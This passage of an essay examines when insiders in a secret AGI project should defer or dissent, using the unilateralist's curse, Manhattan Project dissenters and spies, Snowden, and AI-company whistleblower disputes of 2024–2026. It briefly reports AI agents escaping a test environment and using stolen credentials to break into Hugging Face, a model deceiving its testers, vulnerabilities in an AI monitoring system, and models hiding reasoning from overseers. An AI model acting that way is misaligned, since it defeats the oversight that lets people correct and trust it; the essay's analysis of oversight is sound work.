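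Other duties can outweigh this one. Delmas proposes three conditions for a justified leak:

- *Subject.* The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme or policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- *Act.* The person has tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- *Minimising harm.* The person takes serious precautions, such as editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

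Delmas treats these as constraints that normally apply, and does not require every leak to satisfy all of them perfectly. Edward Snowden made no internal complaint, but he knew that earlier NSA whistleblowers had used lawful channels and suffered for it, so she thinks he had good reason to consider those channels useless. The soldier Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks diplomatic cables without removing the names of people the leak might endanger. Delmas thinks this counts against the leak but does not necessarily make it unjustified.

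The obvious objection is that the leaker decides what the public ought to know, which is the power in dispute. Delmas replies that leakers have usually exposed things that few people would defend hiding. She cites a documentary which reported that most NSA employees who knew about the domestic surveillance programme opposed it. But an employee can oppose a programme and also oppose making it public, so this opposition is not quite the favourable vote that Bostrom and colleagues want insiders to imagine.

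Delmas also says that misguided leakers pose almost no risk if they meet the second and third conditions. That seems too optimistic, because someone can complain through every channel, remove every name and still be wrong about the danger. If competent reviewers have rejected the complaint, that is some evidence that the person is wrong. Working with journalists adds a second opinion, but the leaker chooses whom to ask. Bostrom and colleagues use the press as an example of the curse because, when several outlets have the same secret, only one has to favour publishing it for it to come out.

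In a secret government AGI project, the subject condition might not rule out much. If Kokotajlo is right that training AGI in secret is itself unethical, the public ought to debate the project's existence, and every employee would meet the condition. Whether an insider should defer would then depend mostly on the other two conditions. These favour an engineer who has used the dissent channel and wants to reveal that the project exists and that its model deceives its testers, but they count heavily against one who skips the channel and publishes the training methods.

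Delmas's argument applies less directly to a private company like Bostrom's AGI Corp, because its secrets belong to shareholders and no electorate has agreed to them. An employee there would be bound by their promises to the company, but in her view those promises are less binding when keeping them would conceal something seriously wrong.

Respect for a democratic arrangement also gives staff no reason to defer to leaders who are trying to overturn it. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle could strengthen groups that ought to be weaker, such as a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses do not defer to one another. If a project's director were preparing to seize power, society would likewise be better off if the staff did not defer to one another. An engineer who waited for most colleagues to agree before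 refusing to help would be applying the principle to the wrong group.

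## Whether past insiders were right and what their acts cost

If insiders had always followed the principle of conformity, the public would never have learned many things it is now glad to know. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if we "backtest" the principle on history, it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption would have done more good than harm. Mavericks and dissidents often started what people now regard as progress, against the wishes of most of their contemporaries.

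A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes much of this admission. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone. They want to fit in, they are loyal to their friends, they fear punishment, and they usually struggle to think of anything better than what everyone else is doing. A general rule of deference would add to all this. The post's examples of people who did good by acting alone include:

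- Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false;
- Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis;
- Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery;
- Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Schindler and Tubman defied people who did not share their aims, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to them, and Petrov's job was to assess warnings. A commenter similarly points out that most of the officials who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. Only Semmelweis was in a position much like that of an engineer among well-meaning colleagues, but he could test his idea in one clinic first.

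The post also makes an exception for fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, and AGI would presumably fall under it. The post says that people understand the dangers in these fields, and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". The history of the atomic bomb suggests that the second claim is wrong.

### Why the famous cases look good

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters mainly when things turned out well. Suppose a hundred insiders act alone and thirty of them do good. If people remember 60 per cent of the good acts and 10 per cent of the bad ones, they will remember 18 good acts and 7 bad ones. Lone insiders will then seem to have been right 72 per cent of the time, although only 30 per cent were.

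Some failures become famous. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But few people would think of Austin if asked to name a great nonconformist.

Selection can also hide the opposite mistake, in which an insider keeps quiet about a real danger. If nothing happens for years, nobody learns that the insider had a chance to speak.

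Bostrom and colleagues also have a reply that doesn't depend on selection. Perhaps acting alone did help in the past, because people were far too deferential and the unilateralist's curse happened to offset this. They suspect that this deference has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality. An AGI project would combine that research culture with secrecy rules that punish independence, so it is hard to say whether its staff would defer too much or too little.

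One way to reduce the selection problem is to look at a single organisation and include the dissenters nobody celebrates. The Manhattan Project is the nearest precedent for a secret AGI project, and its dissenters did very different things.

### Joseph Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, followed his conscience both when he started work on the atomic bomb and when he later stopped. Early in 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might release enough neutrons for an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. That August he consulted his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Wertenstein found no fault in the calculations and said he would not do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat. After Germany invaded Poland, Rotblat took the idea to James Chadwick,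 his head of department in Liverpool.

Britain would probably have started its bomb project without Rotblat, although Bostrom and colleagues describe his action as unilaterally triggering it. Rotblat mentions in an interview that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working on the problem independently in Birmingham.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944, having joined the Manhattan Project only because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about a future arms race. Late in 1944, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

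Most of Rotblat's colleagues didn't have Chadwick to tell them the news. In a comment on a blog post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Stan Norris says that Groves tried to limit its spread to keep the scientists working. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that they disagreed with Rotblat. Rotblat also knew of people who shared his doubts but stayed out of scientific curiosity, to save American lives in the war with Japan, or for fear of harming their careers. By his account, though, the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

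The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that its details were false. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He used concern for his wife in Poland as an excuse, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and did not publish his account until 1985.

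His resignation did the project very little harm and didn't appear to change it. He was right about Germany, but he couldn't tell colleagues who might have cared. Resignations from an AGI project would probably have much the same result if its engineers were allowed to leave but not to explain why.

Historians dispute parts of this story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's claim that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and Chadwick had reason to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and he left in December 1944, the month the quarrel surfaced.

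The date of Chadwick's news is uncertain too. Rotblat put it in October, which surprised his interviewer because the American mission found firm evidence only later that year. Rotblat replied that there had been earlier intelligence. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. Wellerstein does not doubt the depth of Rotblat's convictions, but if Brown is right, the project's best-known resignation on principle also suited Rotblat's superiors.

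### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard and his fellow petitioners did almost everything that Bostrom and colleagues would ask. Szilard had helped start the American project in 1939, also because he feared a German bomb. By 1945 that danger had passed, and he tried to reach President Roosevelt privately. Roosevelt died before they could meet, and James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, refused to pass a memo to Truman.

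Szilard then circulated a petition at the project's Chicago laboratory, where he and 69 others signed the final version. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows that this opposition was conditional, though people have often described it as total, and that the dissent in the project's other petitions and reports was conditional too. He counts 171 signatories and authors, including some who wanted the bomb used at once. That is about one in 750 of the project's peak workforce, most of whom didn't know what they were building.

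Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, also had his staff polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, recorded 150 votes:

| What to do with the bomb | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use it in the way most likely to bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
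| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but withhold military use | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 2% |

This is close to the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but the result is hard to interpret because the scientists had not settled what the most popular option, a "military demonstration", meant. Kirstein points out that the term could mean an attack on a military target and was often also a euphemism for bombing cities. On that reading, 61 per cent accepted an attack on Japan as the first step. If the voters had something harmless in mind, 85 per cent wanted to try a milder course first.

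Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, and it then went through Groves's deputy to Groves, who held it for about a week. It reached the War Department on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

The petition did no better at other sites. Edward Teller was going to circulate it at Los Alamos until the director, Robert Oppenheimer, told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having given in. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the army stopped people from circulating the petition at Oak Ridge because it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

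The petition might have changed nothing even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms and threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction", without mentioning an atomic weapon. Japan did not accept, so Truman could have said that he had already met the petitioners' main condition.

Sources also disagree about what the signatories suffered. Someone in the project later compiled lists that classed signatories as "important" or "not important". Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition online, concludes that officials used these lists to retaliate. Kirstein finds evidence of surveillance but none of a purge. The museum says that few signatories were able to continue in weapons work, but some of them had moral objections to doing so. Groves certainly looked for evidence to use against Szilard, and found none.

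### Secrets for the Soviet Union

Ted Hall, the 19-year-old who offered his services to Soviet intelligence, was at Los Alamos in the same year as Rotblat and had a similar worry. According to The Nation, by the summer of 1944 he feared that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. He gave a Soviet courier papers on implosion, which sets off a bomb by squeezing its core with conventional explosives.

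Hall had told only one person about his new job, his Harvard roommate Saville Sax, who became an informant too. Sax already shared Hall's concerns, so he could offer little independent check on Hall's judgment.

Hall also did much more than he had planned. The Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) quotes a 1997 statement in which he said he had planned only a brief meeting to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he was still passing on information after the war, by then about the hydrogen bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but lacked the evidence to charge him. In his statement, Hall did not admit to any specific act of espionage, as The Spokesman-Review noted. He said his younger self had been "far too sure" of himself, but that he was "by no means ashamed of him".

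Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, knew much more. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), citing the historian David Holloway, says Fuchs gave the Soviets key information on implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions. He was a committed communist who had begun spying before he reached Los Alamos, so he was acting at least partly for a foreign power. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

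Estimates of the time he saved the Soviets are fairly consistent. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years in a 1950 interview described in the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Holloway says espionage saved months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together.

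The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Whether the spies did good depends largely on whether the world was safer with a Soviet bomb in 1949 than with one in about 1951. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the journalist David Lindorff's case that Hall and Fuchs may have saved the world by ending the American monopoly and making mutual deterrence possible. The Federation replies, in effect, that the West was not inclined to use its monopoly for a preventive war or risky expansion. Hall could not have known that in 1944, or whether Stalin would behave more aggressively with a bomb. Historians still argue about how much the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea in 1950.

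The revelations about Fuchs's spying definitely influenced one of Truman's two directives on developing the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Wellerstein lists the case among the shocks that defeated officials' attempt to reform American nuclear secrecy. Someone who leaks AGI secrets to prevent a monopoly might likewise speed up the race and make the project more closed.

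It is less clear how much any one spy mattered. Historians long credited Fuchs and a machinist, David Greenglass, with first revealing implosion, but Hall's biographers say Hall did. In 2019 two historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role had been hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Because several people passed on secrets, the Soviets might have learned nearly as much without Hall, though a second source could reassure them that the first was not a trick.

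Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's agents opened letters and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies at Los Alamos. They did build a false case that Rotblat was planning roughly what Hall and Fuchs were doing.

Rotblat and the petitioners did nothing that the principle of conformity forbids, and they had no visible effect on how the government used the bomb. Had Hall followed the principle, he would not have spied, because his colleagues would presumably have voted against it by a huge majority. He and the other spies did change events, perhaps for the worse.

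### Edward Snowden and the NSA

Snowden's 2013 disclosures are a more recent test, and courts have since ruled on some of what he revealed. As a systems administrator, he could read far more than most people at his level. He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had first reported his concerns to more than ten officials, but the NSA said it could find only one relevant email, which asked about legal authorities. He gave a large collection of documents to a few journalists and let them decide what to publish.

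His strongest case concerned a programme that collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that the programme had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A majority of the board also thought the programme lacked a proper legal basis. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and the next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection by the NSA. A second appeals court found the programme illegal in 2020.

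This counts against deferring to well-informed insiders. Judges on a secret court had approved the programme repeatedly for years, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. If Snowden had treated their approval as good evidence, he would have concluded that he was wrong.

His case was weaker against PRISM, through which the NSA obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies. The same board found the core of that surveillance lawful and valuable, but recommended changes. In 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed the law that authorized it.

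James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called Edward Snowden's disclosures the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes unrelated to personal privacy. Snowden denies taking any to Russia, where he received asylum and later citizenship. The journalist Barton Gellman, who had received some of the documents, disputed several of the committee's claims.

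Outsiders can't check most of this, because the detailed assessments are classified and the people making them have an interest in the answer. One alleged harm, the faster spread of commercial encryption, also protected ordinary people from criminals and foreign spies. Clapper said the leaks had brought that spread forward by about seven years, which made surveillance harder for the NSA.

The size of Snowden's leak is the hardest part to defend. A much smaller one could have exposed the telephone programme and would have better met Delmas's requirement to minimise harm. Snowden also told a Hong Kong newspaper about American hacking of computers in China, which had little to do with the rights of Americans. US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest defence, so a jury could not have acquitted him on the grounds that one programme was illegal.

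### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker looked for patterns in a random sample of 30 cases from 1970 onwards, drawn from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the disclosure and the motives. They left a field blank when they couldn't establish the answer, so many of their results are ranges or minimum figures.

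Intelligence was the most common industry, with 20 per cent of cases, and the NSA alone appears three times. Their main findings were these:

- *Motive.* At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had some moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, and at least 27 per cent had a financial motive.
- *Prior internal reporting.* Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, and half went outside straight away. At least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider.
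- *Retaliation.* Most suffered some. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent of the whistleblowers, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, but helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

A third of these people had a grudge, and nearly all of them seem to have cared about right and wrong as well. This mixture matters for a project that wants to judge its dissenters by their sincerity, because an investigator who dismissed complaints from resentful staff would have missed many of these cases.

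Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. The office would pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, probably more than the 10 to 30 per cent that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, and fines would have to exceed the expected gain from breaking the law. The government would ban retaliation and protect anyone who was threatened. Employees could report anonymously, through a lawyer or a secure website, and the office would guard their identities against hackers. It would also need publicity, visible support from officials and industry leaders, enough staff to process the reports, and advisers to help people decide whether they had seen a violation.

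Rewards would work poorly in a government-run AGI project, because a government is unlikely to fine itself. The advisers might be more useful there than in a private company, because an adviser with security clearance could provide the independent opinion that Hall didn't get from his roommate.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and biased towards famous cases. If half of 30 people reported internally first, the true share on the original lists could easily be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. The bias towards famous cases probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

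The sample cannot show whether internal reporting works. If a manager fixes a problem as soon as an engineer mentions it, the engineer won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The people on those lists are disproportionately those whose managers ignored them, so, unsurprisingly, most went to outsiders.

It also cannot show how often insiders are right, because the lists contain people who exposed wrongdoing and leave out those who raised false alarms. At least 90 per cent of the sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which was most often fraud or a breach of safety rules, whereas an AGI engineer might have only an ambiguous test result.

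Figures that include unsuccessful reports look very different. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips may have been true but too minor for a reward, or still under investigation, so these figures don't show that 99.8 per cent were wrong. But investigators have to read many unhelpful reports to find a few valuable ones.

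## What happened to AI company staff who raised alarms, 2024 to 2026

Many leaders of a single AGI project would presumably come from AI companies, so how those companies treat dissenters is a closer guide to how the project would treat them than Beri and Baker's mixed sample is. If the companies voluntarily listen to alarmed staff, the project might too.

The comparison with a single project fails in one important respect, because AI researchers can now change employers. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had previously worked at Anthropic. Someone who lost their job in a single project would have no other frontier laboratory to join, and the project's leaders would not have to worry about losing good people to a competitor. A single project could therefore easily treat dissenters worse than companies do now. Where companies treat them well,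 it might only be because they can leave.

### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. Former staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox reported on these agreements that May. Sam Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the term. The company then released most of its former staff from their promises. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

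Both companies changed course quickly once outsiders were discussing the agreements. This suggests that they respond to publicity, but it is little evidence of how they respond to private complaints, since newspapers seldom hear about complaints that managers settle quietly.

Many of Kokotajlo's colleagues left at around the same time. He told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on long-term safety had gone. He said he couldn't speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

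In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people criticising the company over risks;
- to create an anonymous way for staff to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
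- to let current and former staff raise these concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public. The fourth commitment is the most demanding, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks, and the person leaking would often be the one who judged whether the other channels had failed.

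Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for giving few details of the recklessness it alleged. The criticism is fair, but the signatories' whole complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details. A public warning that reveals no secrets does little harm if it is mistaken, but gives outsiders very little to check.

### What the companies promised

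OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The committee was then about a week old, and VentureBeat noted that many of its members already sat on OpenAI's board. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office released in 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and its channels for whistleblowers, and to say who received the reports.

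OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* that October. Staff can go to a manager, to several other departments or to the hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises that staff may report possible violations of the law to government agencies.

Anthropic put its main promises in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. Reports about that officer's own conduct can go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

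An engineer at Anthropic can therefore report a broken safety rule even if nobody has broken the law. That matters because much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. A danger that nobody foresaw when writing the policy is harder to report this way, because ignoring it might not break any rule.

Both companies created what POGO would call reporting channels. Neither document gives staff who dispute a technical judgement anything like the NRC's process, which includes an independent panel, a written decision and a right of appeal. Neither allows a junior engineer to pause a training run.

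Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping a promise not to retaliate. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague based on his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Both her opposition and the alleged misconduct came before the dismissal, so outsiders can't tell from the timing which one caused it.

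### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arises in the best-documented case so far. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

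Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three had been trying to preserve *monitorability*, which is people's ability to tell what a model is doing, chiefly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's new Astra model that reportedly improved the model's performance but hid more of its reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Later that month OpenAI's security staff called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their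 personal phones, then to show their chats on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

#### What OpenAI alleged

OpenAI said on the day it fired the three safety researchers that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

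On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter in their defence, OpenAI added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not publicly link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

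Two weeks later, on 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the three researchers had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal adds that the company suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs.

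OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. The dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who, according to Free Press Journal, was accused of bugging a room where executives met.

#### What the researchers answered

The researchers deny breaking any rules. Each has described the reason OpenAI gave, and they respond to it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

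| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was seeking an agreement between companies, in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |
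| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

All three say they were not The Information's source and don't know who was. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

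They addressed the letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee that the company had cited in response to the "Right to Warn". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

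#### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. Outsiders have not seen the Signal messages, some of which may no longer exist. No one has publicly identified The Information's source.

OpenAI's phrase "sensitive information" could cover two very different kinds of disclosure. If the three passed on unapproved details of how Astra works, a rival could have learned something valuable from them, and the three had good reason to ask permission first. If they told METR more about the Hugging Face break-in than a manager would have liked, they probably gave rivals very little, and the public may have got a better investigation.

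Some of the evidence cited against OpenAI is weaker than it looks. All three researchers worked on safety, but an inquiry into information reaching outside safety groups would naturally lead to the staff who talk to those groups. The company's silence about details doesn't prove much either, because employers often avoid discussing former staff, and describing a secret to prove that someone leaked it would disclose it further.

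Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the researchers. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. If that is accurate, he received much less explanation than an NRC employee gets after losing a technical argument.

The disappearing messages are ambiguous too. Many people use them routinely for privacy, and Greenblatt has worked at Redwood Research, which tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system with METR that summer, so some contact with OpenAI's staff would not have been surprising. But when staff share sensitive material in disappearing messages, it is hard for anyone to confirm later that they were careful.

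Wang's account is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's. Few employers would dismiss someone for one accidental click that she reported within minutes. OpenAI referred to a pattern of violations, which implies that it believes more happened, but it has not said what.

#### The dispute over outside evaluators

Critics focused on the timing of the dismissals. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that on 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days after he signed.

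A company can, without hypocrisy, want evaluators to see a lot under a contract and still forbid its staff to brief other people informally. But Korbak dealt with METR because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so if he is right about why he lost his job, that distinction does little to defend OpenAI.

Koch's stronger argument concerns OpenAI's record of disclosure. The company revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and outside investigators found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Staff and evaluators who speak freely to each other are more valuable when the company is slow to tell the public.

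METR's work shows that outsiders can find flaws in a company's safeguards but may have to rely on the company's word that they have been fixed. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI. METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live system, but METR had not verified the fixes, according to EconoTimes. In late October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which suggests that it had not abandoned external review altogether. It did not say how freely its staff could talk to them.

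OpenAI's leaders do not seem to have dismissed the researchers' main worry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described monitorability as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", a remark the three quote with approval. The company could therefore have accepted their concern while objecting to how they pursued it. A single project's leaders might likewise welcome warnings from staff as long as nobody outside could check how they had responded.

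The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on who is right. If OpenAI had good grounds but its staff can't tell what is allowed, careful people will probably tell evaluators less than the company wants them to. The researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but Forlini also describes continuing controversy inside the company.

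OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later wrote *Lock Down the Labs*, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's summary of an interview with Aschenbrenner, reports his claim that he also received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the danger of Chinese espionage. If his account is right, even an insider who wanted more secrecy was reprimanded for bypassing his managers.

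In a classified project, outsiders would probably never have learned enough to have this argument. The three researchers published a four-page defence within a week of losing their jobs, and journalists could compare it with the company's statements. Staff in a secret project might commit a crime by describing the allegations against them, and the outside evaluator would need a security clearance that the same project could help revoke.

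### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote a letter that drew criticism and a response in Congress. His case is more like Kokotajlo's than those of the three OpenAI researchers, because he could choose when to leave and how to present his reasons. The three researchers first had to answer their employer's accusations.

When someone resigns and then issues a warning, people can also debate whether the warning is right without first settling whether the company had a good reason to dismiss the person who gave it. The OpenAI case mixed those two questions. But a resignation also means that the company loses an employee who was willing to object, and the former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. The field changes every few months, so someone who resigned in September may know little about the models in training the following spring.

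Leo Szilard and his fellow petitioners also never got a response from Congress. Members of Congress can question a private company's managers in public and ask its competitors whether they have seen the same danger. With a single government project, they would be questioning another part of the government and would have no competitors to ask.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Coxon acted alone, but earlier that summer, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and that Wang coined the term "pacing".

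The companies' leaders partly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. It is unclear how much the letter influenced any of them, because the same events may have worried both them and their staff.

An open letter largely avoids the unilateralist's curse, however many people sign it, because it only asks someone else to act. If the 1,100 signatories were wrong, the government could ignore them. The number of signatures matters more as evidence that they were right, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people had the chance to sign.

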